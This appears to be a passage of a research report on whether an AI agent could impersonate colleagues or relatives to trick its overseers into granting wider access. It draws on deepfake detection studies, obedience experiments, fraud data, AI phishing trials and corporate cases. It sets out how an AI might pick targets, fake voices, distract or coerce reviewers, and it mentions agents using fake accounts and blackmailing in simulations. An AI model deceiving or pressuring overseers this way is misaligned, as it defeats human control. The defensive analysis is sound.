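Some tools can animate a face from a single photograph, but more footage usually makes a better copy. A convincing fake of a colleague also needs a matching voice, and on a live call the software has to work in real time.

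Older research suggests that people are poor at detecting deepfakes. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 56 papers in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, and titled the preprint *As good as chance*. They ran their searches in 2024, so the fakes studied are now at least two years old. Deepfakes have improved since then, though viewers may also have become more suspicious.

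Newer results vary widely. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), viewers caught 282 of 390 deepfake videos (72 percent) and wrongly flagged 82 of 390 real ones (21 percent). They were equally confident about both kinds, even though they were worse at judging the fakes. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) let people watch silent videos for as long as they liked. Neither the viewers' answers nor measurements of their brain and eye activity revealed the deepfakes. Viewers identified human look-alikes more easily, so a digital copy may now be a better double than an actor. However, an impostor on a call would have to speak, which could provide clues that the silent videos lacked.

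For still images, *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies and reports that untrained people often performed near chance with high-quality fake faces. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) report in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* that accuracy reached only 62 percent even in experiments designed to improve detection. These results matter less for the permission request, because an impostor can use a real photograph of the research lead.

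Live calls matter more, but there is little evidence on how well people judge them. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) used live two-person calls but tested software that tracks where the callers look, rather than people's judgment.

An imitation should be easier to spot on a live call in some ways, because the impostor cannot discard a bad take and the viewer can ask an unexpected question. But the viewer also has to follow the conversation, and can easily blame a strange-looking mouth on the connection. It is unclear which effect is stronger, so results from recorded clips are a poor guide to how well an engineer would spot a fake research lead on a call.

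### Why most alarms would be false

Results from the different experiments are easier to compare as hit rates and false alarm rates.

| Test | Fakes caught | Genuine items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Text chat with someone the judge knows, best model using samples (Shi and colleagues) | 75% | 29% |
| Text chat with someone the judge knows, best fine-tuned model (Shi and colleagues) | 56% | 29% |
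| Voice clips (Barrington and colleagues) | 61% | 33% |
| Cleaned voice clips, first experiment (Lavan and colleagues) | 42% | 38% |
| Video clips (*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*) | 72% | 21% |

At least half of the items in each of these tests were fake, whereas nearly every message or call from a colleague at work is genuine. The share that is fake is called the *base rate*. When it is low, most of the items that even a fairly accurate judge flags as fake will be genuine.

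Suppose an engineer receives 1,000 video calls that appear to come from colleagues, 10 of which are fake, and judges them as accurately as the viewers in the last row of the table did.

1. The engineer catches 72 percent of the 10 fake calls, or about 7.
2. The engineer also flags 21 percent of the 990 genuine calls, or about 208.
3. That makes about 215 alarms, of which only 7, or around 3 percent, are correct.

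If *b* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*). If one call in 100 is fake, the engineer's false alarm rate would have to fall from 21 percent to about 0.7 percent for half of the alarms to be correct. One in 100 is probably far too high for most workplaces. If one call in 10,000 were fake and the false alarm rate stayed at 21 percent, only about 1 alarm in 2,900 would be correct.

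After wrongly doubting a few colleagues, the engineer would start to speak up only when something seemed badly wrong. The engineer would then raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the fakes. The rates in the table come from people whose only job was to judge what they saw or heard, and both would probably be much lower in an ordinary working week.

How much false alarms matter also depends on how the engineer responds to them. Ringing the research lead for 30 seconds after each of 208 false alarms in 1,000 calls would be a nuisance, but if each one started a security investigation, the company would soon tell the engineer to stop.

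### Does it help to know the person?

Most of the voice and video experiments used strangers, so they may underestimate how well a close colleague would do.

Knowing a person seems to help in telling their real writing from an AI imitation. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu et al., 2026) imitated a volunteer using about ten years of private messages, then asked people to rank several replies to the same question, one real and the rest AI-generated, by how likely each was to have come from the volunteer. Five strangers, who had seen only a basic profile, ranked some of the AI's replies above the real ones. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real reply first more often than they did any imitation. The study was very small and tested only one person's imitation by a small model, but it compared friends and strangers directly.

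Being used to someone's messages may help people spot an imitation more than being close to that person does. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, people who often texted the person were better at telling whether they were talking to an AI, while friends and siblings who rarely texted struggled. An engineer could know the research lead well from meetings but have little idea how the lead types. Someone who has only exchanged messages with a remote colleague has no memory of that colleague's voice to compare with a call.

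The evidence on familiar voices is less direct. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones and recordings of their own voice and a friend's. They found the clones less trustworthy than the recordings or about the same, whereas strangers tended to rate the clones higher. People who know a voice may therefore sense that something is wrong with a clone, but the researchers asked for impressions, and vague unease might not make someone hang up.

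*Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) also lists familiarity with the subject among the factors that affect how well people spot deepfakes. In a study of faked political speeches cited by Barrington and colleagues, viewers were at least 80 percent accurate, one of the better results for humans. They may have done well because they already knew how the politicians sounded, although speeches are also quite unlike ordinary conversation.

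Engineers at a large company get many requests from people they barely know. An AI that can choose whom to impersonate could pick someone senior enough to approve the request but unfamiliar enough that the engineer doesn't clearly remember how they write or speak.

### What if nobody has warned them?

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were looking for fakes or concentrating on who was speaking, whereas the engineer who receives the permission request on a Friday evening is trying to finish work. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that people in everyday conversation tend to assume others are who they claim to be, so an imitation that goes undetected in a test would probably be harder to detect outside it.

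In experiments by Barrington and colleagues, listeners who had not been warned about AI accepted a clone as the real speaker about 80 percent of the time, while those who knew to listen for AI missed 39 percent of the clones. But the two groups were answering different questions, so the warning cannot explain the whole gap and might explain little of it. The best way to measure the warning's effect would be to give both groups the same task.

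People can also suspect an impostor without considering that it might be an AI. The friends in Wellyanto and colleagues' study were looking for an impostor, but when the researchers asked them afterwards whether any of the players might have been an AI, only 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it. That number may be too high, because the question could have planted the idea. Demir, the student in the AISI incident, made the same mistake when he took the agent for a human hacker.

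Warnings probably make people doubt genuine colleagues too. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 real recordings to two groups of listeners. The group that heard them mixed with generic AI voices, which were fairly easy to spot, called 81 percent of the real voices human. The group that heard them mixed with clones called only 62 percent human, so better fakes made listeners less willing to believe real voices. An engineer who has just heard about a voice-cloning attack may be more likely to catch the next clone, but also more likely to hang up on the real research lead.

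## Why do people obey a message that seems to come from a boss, a colleague or a relative?

People obey impostors mostly for the same reasons they obey real bosses, colleagues and relatives. They defer to authority, help the people they work with and go along with what others seem to have agreed. They also check less when they are rushed or afraid for someone they love. These habits are usually sensible, because an engineer who demanded proof of identity before every small favour would get little done and hold up everyone else.

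The permission request relies on several of these habits at once. It uses a senior person's name, resembles requests the engineer has granted before, and sets a deadline.

### Authority

The best-known experiments on obedience took place at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. The psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with a study of learning. Each volunteer acted as a "teacher" and read pairs of words to a "learner" in the next room. Whenever the learner made a mistake, the teacher had to press a switch that seemed to give him an electric shock. Each shock was stronger than the last, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but he cried out in pain and eventually stopped responding. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter in the room told the teacher to continue.

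In this basic version, 25 of 40 volunteers went all the way to 450 volts, about 500 times the share psychiatrists had predicted after reading a description of the experiment. Milgram also ran 22 other versions, and obedience varied widely among them. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked his original data sheets and pooled 21 of the 23 versions, with 740 volunteers, to see which features of the situation were associated with obedience. The versions below are the most relevant to impersonation.

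| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version, with the experimenter in the room | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Experimenter leaves but can be reached by phone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Two fellow teachers urge the volunteer to obey | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
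| Volunteer chooses the voltage, with no orders | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |
| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Learner is the volunteer's friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |

In Milgram's experiments, obedience roughly halved when the experimenter left the room and gave his instructions by phone. Across two almost identical versions of this setup, 24 of 80 volunteers (30 percent) went to the end. Milgram reported that some people, knowing the experimenter couldn't see them, told him they were raising the voltage while they kept giving the mildest shock.

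Volunteers also needed a clear instruction. When they could choose the voltage themselves, only one person in 40 went to the maximum. When one experimenter said to stop while another said to continue, most people stopped. An engineer who hears from a second senior person that granting the access is a bad idea may therefore find it much easier to refuse.

Later researchers found serious problems with Milgram's methods. Haslam and colleagues note that many volunteers seem to have doubted the experiment was real, and someone who thinks the shocks are fake has little reason to stop. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four prompts in his script to keep people going. Both problems could have inflated the headline figure. Milgram also designed the versions ad hoc and tested each on only 20 or 40 people, so the large differences in the table are more trustworthy than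 the small ones.

The basic finding still appears in recent research, though. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) ran a similar experiment with a much lower limit of 150 volts, and 36 of 40 people in the standard version pressed every switch.

Researchers also disagree about why people obeyed. Milgram thought they came to see themselves as instruments of the experimenter and stopped feeling responsible. *Shock Treatment*, which restaged his experiments in 2015, rejects the idea that people obey blindly and argues that those who do harm under orders are often committed to a cause they share with the person in charge. If that's right, the engineer may grant access more because they also want the experiments to succeed than because the research lead is senior. Staff who care about their work would then be no harder to deceive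 than staff who do as they are told.

### A doctor on the telephone

Milgram's volunteers had an obvious reason to refuse, since a man was screaming in the next room. Most orders at work are much less alarming. The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues tested a more ordinary order in a study published in 1966. A stranger telephoned nurses on duty in a hospital, gave a made-up name and said he was a doctor. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten and promised to sign the paperwork when he arrived.

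The nurses had several reasons to refuse. Hospital rules did not allow such orders by phone, Astroten was not on the list of approved drugs, and the label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. The researchers had invented the drug and put a bottle of harmless pills in the medicine cabinet. Still, 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give it to the patient before an observer stopped them. When Hofling's team described the same situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would refuse.

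Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 and got nearly the opposite result. This time the caller ordered an excessive dose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and they were free to consult other people. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give it.

The caller's identity doesn't explain the difference, because in the second study he used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, which should have made the order more convincing. The nurses' knowledge of the drug probably mattered more. A nurse who had never heard of Astroten could judge the dose only by the label, whereas one who had often given Valium could recognise a dangerous dose. Nurses in the second study could also consult someone, which gave them a chance to learn that a colleague was worried too. Nurses may also have become more willing to challenge doctors in the 11 years between the studies. Because all of this changed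 at once, the two experiments can't show how much each change contributed.

Like the nurses in the second study, the engineer in the permission request has years of experience and colleagues to ask. But experience helps only if the request looks wrong. Too much Valium is dangerous no matter who orders it, while write access until Monday may be reasonable if the research lead wants it. Late on a Friday the engineer may also have nobody to consult, which makes the situation closer to that of the nurses in Hofling's study.

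### A caller claiming to be the police

A series of telephone hoaxes in the United States shows that a claim of authority can lead people to follow extreme orders outside an experiment. For at least ten years from 1994, a man phoned restaurants and grocery stores, mostly in small towns, and said that he was a police officer. He persuaded managers to strip-search employees, and in at least two cases a customer, supposedly as part of an investigation. People in 30 states reported more than 70 such calls. Police arrested a suspect after a call to a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, in 2004, but a jury acquitted him.

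The managers had only the caller's word for who he was. Unlike Milgram's absent experimenter, he stayed on the line and gave instructions one step at a time, so they had little chance to stop and think. In the Mount Washington case, he also claimed to have the manager's boss on another line. The abuse ended after a man the caller had tried to involve refused to take part. The manager then phoned her boss, who had been asleep at home.

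These cases show that some people will carry out extreme instructions from a voice they have never heard before. They can't show how often the method worked, because managers who hung up had less reason to report the call. The lie was exposed as soon as someone checked it through a separate channel, by calling the boss.

### Routine cooperation

Authority may not be necessary. The research lead's message doesn't order the engineer to do anything, and a colleague of equal rank could send the same one. People at work do each other small favours all day, and the person asking is nearly always who they seem to be. Refusing causes an immediate problem, such as a stalled experiment or an annoyed colleague, while the benefit is invisible unless the request turns out to be fake.

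People also go along with something harmful more easily when their own part in it is small. In the version of Milgram's experiment with the highest obedience, the volunteer only read out the words while someone else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. Obedience also fell as the victim got closer. When the volunteers could not hear the learner cry out, 26 of 40 went to 450 volts. When the learner was in the same room, 16 did, and when they had to hold his hand to a metal plate, 12 did.

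An engineer who gives an AI agent access to a storage area is more like the Milgram participant who only read out words than the one who gave the shocks. The change takes a minute, any harm would come later from what the agent does with the access, and there may be no identifiable victim. Milgram's results are the most famous evidence on obedience, but his participants had far more to deter them than the engineer would.

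### Urgency

A deadline gives people more to lose by checking a message. On a quiet morning, the engineer loses a few minutes by waiting for the research lead to return a call. If the experiments will stall within the hour, waiting means the job fails, and the engineer may have to explain why.

Fraudsters create this pressure on purpose. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has warned about text messages that demand payment for unpaid road tolls and threaten late fees or a suspended vehicle registration if the recipient doesn't pay right away (FTC, 2026). It advises people to contact the toll agency using a number or website they already know is real.

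An urgent request can also look like a precaution. According to the FTC (2026), some of the costliest impersonation frauds begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, and convince people to move their money to protect it. Staff who oversee AI systems might fall for the same approach, since they expect to deal with security problems and know some of them can't wait. This is an inference from consumer fraud, and staff with an established emergency procedure would be better able to resist than a bank customer.

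### The apparent agreement of others

People look to others when they are unsure what to do, so an impostor may pretend that other people have already agreed. The agent in the AISI incident did this when it used a second invented account to vouch for its own malicious code.

Milgram's results suggest that made-up agreement adds less to obedience than one might expect. When two actors posing as fellow teachers urged the volunteer to obey, obedience rose from 62.5 to 72.5 percent, and Haslam and colleagues found that the effect of such pressure was of borderline statistical significance. In another version, the experimenter gave no orders. The volunteer and two actors each proposed a voltage, and the lowest proposal counted. The actors always proposed an increase, but only 7 of 40 volunteers went along with them to the maximum.

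Refusal had a much larger effect. When the two fellow teachers defied the experimenter, obedience fell to 10 percent. This may be partly because obedience had more room to fall than to rise, but refusal also had more influence on GitHub, where one student's public objection outweighed two accounts vouching for the code.

The engineer who gets the permission request privately would not hear a colleague object to it. A colleague might know that the research lead is on a plane, or might have turned down the same request an hour earlier, but can't say so without knowing about the message. An impostor who writes to one person at a time may therefore gain more by keeping doubters out of the conversation than by inventing supporters.

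### Fear for a relative

In a family-emergency fraud, a caller poses as a relative who is in jail or badly hurt and needs money immediately. In a false kidnapping, the caller claims to be holding a relative and demands a ransom. The relative is usually safe and knows nothing about it.

AI has made fake emergencies and kidnappings easier to stage. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes "distress" scams that use voice cloning to imitate a loved one in trouble. These scams traditionally targeted grandparents, but the FBI says callers now also imitate other relatives and close friends in different kinds of emergency. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) warns of supposed kidnappers who take photos from social media and alter them to look like proof that they have the person. Close inspection often reveals errors, such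 as a missing scar or tattoo. To prevent that inspection, some criminals send the photos in messages that soon disappear.

Panic makes people worse at noticing such errors, but a threat to a relative also changes what it is reasonable to do. A parent who thinks there's only a 5 percent chance that the kidnapping is real might still pay $2,000, because refusing would be so terrible if it were. The fraud can therefore work on someone who doesn't really believe it. An engineer who is 95 percent sure that a message at work is fake, by contrast, would have no reason to act on it.

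Calling the relative is the best response to this kind of fear, because it takes little effort and often shows whether the danger is real. The criminal therefore has to prevent the call by staying on the phone, demanding secrecy or threatening violence if payment is late. The FBI advises people to always try to contact the loved one before considering payment, and suggests that families agree on a code word.

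### How common are these frauds?

The FTC received more reports about imposter scams in 2025 than about any other kind of fraud. People reported losing $3.5 billion to them, nearly three times as much as in 2020. But few of the reported scams involve someone posing as a relative. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) lists 34,377 reports of people posing as family or friends, about 4 percent of all imposter reports in 2024. More than 450,000 reports involved people posing as businesses.

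The number of family and friend reports was also slightly higher in 2022, at 37,340, before voice cloning tools became as cheap and convincing as they are now. This is some evidence that cloned voices haven't caused a surge in such frauds, but it's far from conclusive because many victims never report them. The FTC (2025) cites research in which only 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies.

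According to the FBI, victims reported losing just over $5 million to distress scams in 2025, compared with $632 million to investment scams involving AI. Some victims of either kind of scam may not have realised that AI was involved.

None of these numbers gives the chance that a particular attempt will succeed. According to Quartz (2026), about four in five people who reported an imposter scam to the FTC in 2025 had lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700. This doesn't mean one attempt in five works, because people who ignore a scam often don't report it, and people who fall for one may be too embarrassed to.

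### What could a relative's voice gain from an overseer?

A relative has great emotional influence over an overseer but no authority at work. An engineer would be baffled if their daughter phoned to ask for write access to a storage cluster, so an AI imitating her would be more likely to gain something indirectly, by distracting, hurrying or threatening the engineer.

The simplest use of such a message would be to distract the overseer. Someone who hears that their child is in hospital will leave their desk without asking many questions, and nobody would blame them. But their absence helps the AI only if it can act without their approval or if a less careful colleague takes over. Otherwise, it delays the AI.

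A reviewer who stays a few more minutes after a frightening call to clear the queue would be in a hurry. With ten changes waiting, they might approve all of them after a glance. The AI wouldn't need to mention the change it wanted, so the call and the approval would seem unrelated. But the effect is hard to predict, because a frightened reviewer might just as easily leave everything until Monday.

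*Coercion* is the only one of the three in which the AI would ask for the approval openly. An AI posing as a kidnapper could demand that an engineer change an agent's permissions, and some people would do it. But kidnappers ordinarily want money, so a demand for access to a computing cluster would give the company and the police a strong clue about where to look. The company could also withdraw the access once it learned of the threat, whereas a family may never recover a ransom. The AI could use the access only until then, though with some kinds of access that might be enough.

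None of the known incidents involving AI agents included a fake call from a relative. In Anthropic's simulations, models blackmailed a fictional executive over an affair, so models may try to use someone's private life against them. But for a small change like the one in the permission request, a dull message from a colleague would probably work better and attract less attention.

### Are people the weakest link?

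Security professionals often say that people are the weakest link, meaning that it's easier to deceive an employee than to break into a well-defended computer. Hofling's experiment and the strip-search calls support this up to a point. Most of Hofling's nurses broke several rules for a stranger, and the strip-search caller manipulated people using only a telephone.

But there is weaker evidence for the phrase's other implication, that the problem is gullible people. Milgram's volunteers came from the general public, and the share who obeyed ranged from 2.5 to 92.5 percent depending on the situation he put them in. Differences in character between groups of 40 volunteers are unlikely to explain that range. Almost all nurses complied in one study, but almost all refused in another where the drug was familiar and they could ask someone.

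Individual differences still matter. In Milgram's basic version, 25 of 40 people obeyed and 15 refused, in the same room and under the same orders. The features that Haslam and colleagues examined explained about 30 percent of the variation in obedience, by a rough statistical measure. The rest could reflect personality, doubts about whether the shocks were real, or chance, none of which their analysis measured. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* describes a method that could compare personality and situation more directly. Participants knowingly give each other real shocks, so there is no cover story for them to see through.

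Fraud data also make it hard to single out one vulnerable group. Who is vulnerable seems to depend a good deal on the kind of story the fraudster tells. The FTC found that Americans aged 60 and over reported losing money to fraud at a lower rate than younger adults in 2024, although many people assume that older people are the easiest to deceive. Those who did lose money typically lost more. Older adults were five times as likely as younger people to report a loss to a tech support scam, but much less likely to report one to an investment or job scam.

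An AI company would also struggle to find its most compliant engineers by asking them. The nurses who told Hofling's team that they would refuse were probably sincere, and the psychiatrists who read Milgram's plan were experts on human behaviour, but both groups predicted less obedience than the experiments found.

Small chances of compliance add up when an impostor can try several people. If ten engineers decide independently and each has a 10 percent chance of complying, the chance that at least one complies is about 65 percent. Cutting each engineer's chance to 1 percent would lower that to about 10 percent. The experiments suggest that a company could get closer to that reduction by making it normal to consult a colleague than by trying to hire people who never defer to anyone.

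## How often does impersonation succeed against organisations?

Nobody knows how often impersonation succeeds against organisations, because nobody counts all the failed attempts. It succeeds often enough that victims reported losing about $3 billion to business email compromise in 2025. In two experiments that sent AI-written emails to real people, between 10 and 56 percent clicked on a link in a personalised message. Clicking a link is a much smaller step than giving an AI agent wider access, so these rates don't apply directly to requests for that access.

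### What the fraud figures show

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime, mostly from people and businesses in the United States. The FBI says the center's figures for business email compromise have changed little in three years.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |

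Only investment fraud cost victims more in 2025. The average loss per complaint was about $123,000, so a criminal can profit even if many attempts fail.

The figures don't show how often criminals fail. The 24,768 complaints would mean a success rate of about 10 percent if they came from 250,000 attempts, but only about 0.1 percent if they came from 25 million. The figures also leave out unreported cases, as CyberScoop notes. The category is broader than impersonation because it includes cases where a criminal broke into a real email account and wrote from there, which deceives the recipient in much the same way but takes different skills.

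Only 135 of the complaints in 2025 mentioned AI, and they accounted for about 1 percent of the losses. Both figures are probably too low, since the FBI labels a complaint as AI-related only when it mentions AI. Still, total losses were only about 3 percent higher in 2025 than in 2023, although AI tools improved greatly in between. Perhaps the criminals' emails were already convincing enough, and the hard part was getting the money out.

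Unlike access, money is also something banks can sometimes recover. In 2025 an FBI team tried to stop $1.16 billion in fraudulent transfers of various kinds and froze 58 percent of the money. A company can withdraw an AI agent's access in seconds once it notices the mistake, but it can't undo what the agent has already copied or changed.

### Experiments with AI-written emails

Experiments can count failures as well as successes. In the best-known one, researchers sent phishing emails to 101 people, mostly students and others connected to universities (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*). The participants had signed up for what they thought would be targeted marketing emails. For some of them, an AI tool searched the web for information about the recipient, wrote a short profile and used it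 to write an email. A typical message came from an invented research coordinator who claimed to have read the recipient's recent paper and wanted to collaborate.

The AI's emails did as well as those by human experts, and both did far better than ordinary phishing. But each group had only about 25 people, so although 54 percent clicked on the AI's emails, the true rate could easily be anywhere from the mid-30s to the low 70s. Only 60 of the 101 participants showed any sign of activity, so some may never have seen their email. The experiment used models from 2024. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is a journal version with the same click rates, so it isn't evidence about newer models.

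A much larger experiment found lower rates. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, targeted 7,741 employees of a German university, TU Braunschweig, as part of its regular security training. Their AI models started with only a person's email address. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each.

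| Type of email | Clicked, Heiding and colleagues | Clicked, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, based on older phishing emails | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Targeted, written by people | 54% | 24.2% |
| Targeted, written by AI | 54% | 10.4% |
| Targeted, written by AI with human help | 56% | Not tested |

(The rates for Czybik and colleagues are shares of the emails delivered. Their paper gives 10.0 percent for the AI's targeted emails because it divides by the number sent.)

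Differences between the participants probably explain much of the gap between the two experiments. Heiding's volunteers had asked for emails related to their interests, and a student who wants a research position has good reason to open an invitation to apply for one. The staff in Germany had received a warning a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming. However, the university let the test emails through its spam filter, which might otherwise have caught some of them.

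The German experiment also used fairly small AI models run on the researchers' own machines, and the researchers regard the result as a conservative lower bound. The human author's much higher click rate suggests that better emails were possible with the same information. Today's best models would probably close at least some of that gap, but neither experiment tested them.

### How much does personal information help?

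Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. The effect may be smaller, because most of the generic emails went to staff about whom the researchers had found nothing online, and these people may differ from their colleagues in other ways. The researchers also sent generic emails to some staff who did have information online, and between 3.3 and 7.6 percent of them clicked, depending on the version of the email and the amount of information. Personalised emails still got a higher click rate than this, but the gap was smaller.

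The AI's personalised emails were least effective on staff with the most public information. Only 6.3 percent of them clicked, compared with about 12 percent of staff with little or a moderate amount. Professors with long web pages may get so many flattering invitations that they ignore them all. The models also tended to use less of a long profile in the email. An agent inside the company would have a different kind of information from these career details, such as which of a person's computing jobs failed that morning.

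All the senders in these two experiments were strangers. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) comes closer to the permission request, because its emails appeared to come from inside the recipients' organisation. The researchers tested several templates on roughly 9,000 university employees and found that AI-written emails worked as well as human-written ones, and sometimes better. The emails were not personalised, though, so none sounded like a particular colleague.

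Some researchers decide against sending personalised phishing emails to the people they are written for. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) cites serious ethical concerns about doing so, and instead asked participants how suspicious the emails seemed. This may be one reason why so little of the evidence on the newest models covers what people do when they receive such emails.

### What does a click measure?

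A click on a link doesn't show that the person believed the message or that an attack would have worked. People also click out of curiosity or to see where a suspicious link leads. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a click alone is often not enough to compromise a computer, because modern security software checks links and blocks automatic downloads. The attacker usually needs the person to do something else, such as type in a password.

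To grant the permission request, the engineer would have to deliberately change an agent's access, which leaves a record with the engineer's name on it. Fewer people would presumably do that than click on an invitation to a conference. Neither experiment measured how many of those who click would also approve a harmful request. If it were one in 20, a figure made up for illustration, the 10.4 percent in the German experiment would fall to about 0.5 percent.

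But click rates could also underestimate how often the permission request would work. The request contains no link, so advice about links and odd web addresses doesn't help the engineer. It also seems to come from a colleague, about a job the engineer remembers, whereas the people in these experiments got an email from a stranger. The request's success rate could therefore be higher or lower than the click rates.

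### Conversations and phone calls

An impostor who can reply has more chances to persuade than one who sends a single email, but also more chances to make a mistake. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 volunteers chatted by text with two partners every day for a week. They believed both were human, but one was an AI agent built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent of volunteers, while the human partners persuaded 18 percent.

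Installing an app is closer to granting access than clicking a link is. The AI also made bad mistakes, including forgetting one person's name and introducing itself twice, but people accepted excuses such as forgetfulness. Some suspected that it was an AI, but nearly all of them convinced themselves otherwise.

There are good reasons not to take the 46 percent as typical, however. The sample was tiny, and the researchers had told the volunteers to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. The human partners had only six hours of training and talked to the volunteers as part of their jobs, so they may have been less attentive company. The two apps also differed. The researchers say that the result reflects trust in a low-stakes setting and doesn't predict how many people would lose money.

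Phone calls are harder to assess. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested vishing, or phishing by phone, on volunteers who played employees of a made-up company. They answered calls without knowing that the callers were AI bots trying to extract confidential information. Many gave some away, including people who had heard warnings about such calls. But the secrets were fictional, so the volunteers lost nothing by revealing them.

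The more recent *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026) suggests the opposite. Participants looked at examples of different scams and said whether they would go along with them. The phone scams succeeded only 6.6 percent of the time, compared with 48.3 percent for phishing emails, and the most common reason people gave for refusing a call was distrust. The researchers suggest that people have become wary of scam calls because they have had so many.

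People are poor at predicting their own obedience. In Hofling's study, nurses said they would refuse an order that other nurses obeyed when they received it. Distrust of unknown callers may also do little to protect an engineer who thinks the caller is the research lead.

### Where did real attempts succeed or fail?

Well-documented cases can't provide a success rate, because companies tend to publicise attacks that they stopped or that lost them too much money to hide. The cases do show where an attempt failed or what allowed it to succeed. The four below are from 2024 and 2025.

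#### Arup

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The message concerned a confidential transaction, according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*. The employee was suspicious at first, but he then joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several other colleagues. Fortune (2024) reports that he put his doubts aside and sent $25.6 million in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud when he contacted headquarters.

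The first message did not convince the employee, and the fraud would probably have ended there if he had rung headquarters. The video call succeeded because it seemed to answer his doubts. According to Dezeen, police said he felt reassured by people who looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised. But the fraudsters had arranged the call, so it was no more independent a check than replying to the original message to ask whether it was genuine.

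Arup's payment process then failed too. The company could have asked someone else before each of the 15 transfers, but no check stopped the money in time. The fraudsters didn't have to break into Arup's computers. Rob Greig, the company's chief information officer, told the World Economic Forum (2025) that copying a voice, image or video takes very little technical skill.

#### Ferrari

A few months later, an executive at Ferrari received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, mentioning a big acquisition and asking for discretion. The unfamiliar number made the executive suspicious, but the impostor had an explanation ready when they spoke by phone, according to Motor1. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* says the imitated voice even had Vigna's southern Italian accent, though the executive noticed slight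 inconsistencies in tone.

The executive then apologised and asked the caller which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The caller hung up.

This attempt got about as far as the one at Arup had before the video call. Both targets had doubts, but Ferrari's executive resolved his by asking a question the impostor hadn't prepared for. The question worked because the fraudster was an outsider. If Vigna had recommended the book in a company chat channel, an AI agent with access to that channel might have found the title.

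#### Wiz

In October 2024 Assaf Rappaport, chief executive of the cybersecurity company Wiz, said that dozens of his employees had received a voice message imitating him, in an attempt to steal their login details. They realised it was fake because the attackers had copied his voice from a recording of a speech, and he talks differently in everyday life (Shibu, Entrepreneur).

This attempt failed because the imitation was unconvincing, so nobody had to decide whether to comply. The staff were lucky that the attackers had no samples of how Rappaport talks to colleagues. An agent that could listen to recorded meetings would have had them.

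#### Marks and Spencer

The April 2025 attack on the British retailer Marks and Spencer is the closest of the four to the permission request, because the attackers wanted access. Archie Norman, the company's chairman, told a parliamentary committee that July that they had got in through a sophisticated impersonation involving a third party. According to press reports, they posed as an employee and persuaded an outside IT help desk to reset a password. The company stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks and estimated that the attack would reduce its profits by about £300 million, before insurance and other savings.

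Help desks reset passwords all day, so the request would have seemed as routine as one to grant an agent access until Monday. Help desk staff rarely know the employees who call them, so the person who handled it was unlikely to notice if the voice was wrong. The attackers may not have needed a voice clone, but they did need enough personal details to pass as the right employee, and an agent inside a company could easily find those.

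The Ferrari executive and the Wiz staff had some idea of how their chief executives normally spoke, and the Ferrari executive could also ask about a recent conversation. But the Arup employee was misled because he recognised his colleagues. Four cases are too few to say how much familiarity helps overall.

### What happens when there are many targets?

An impostor who fails with one employee can try another. Suppose the impostor tries *n* employees, and each has the same probability *p* of being deceived, regardless of how the others respond. The chance that all *n* resist is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is deceived is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

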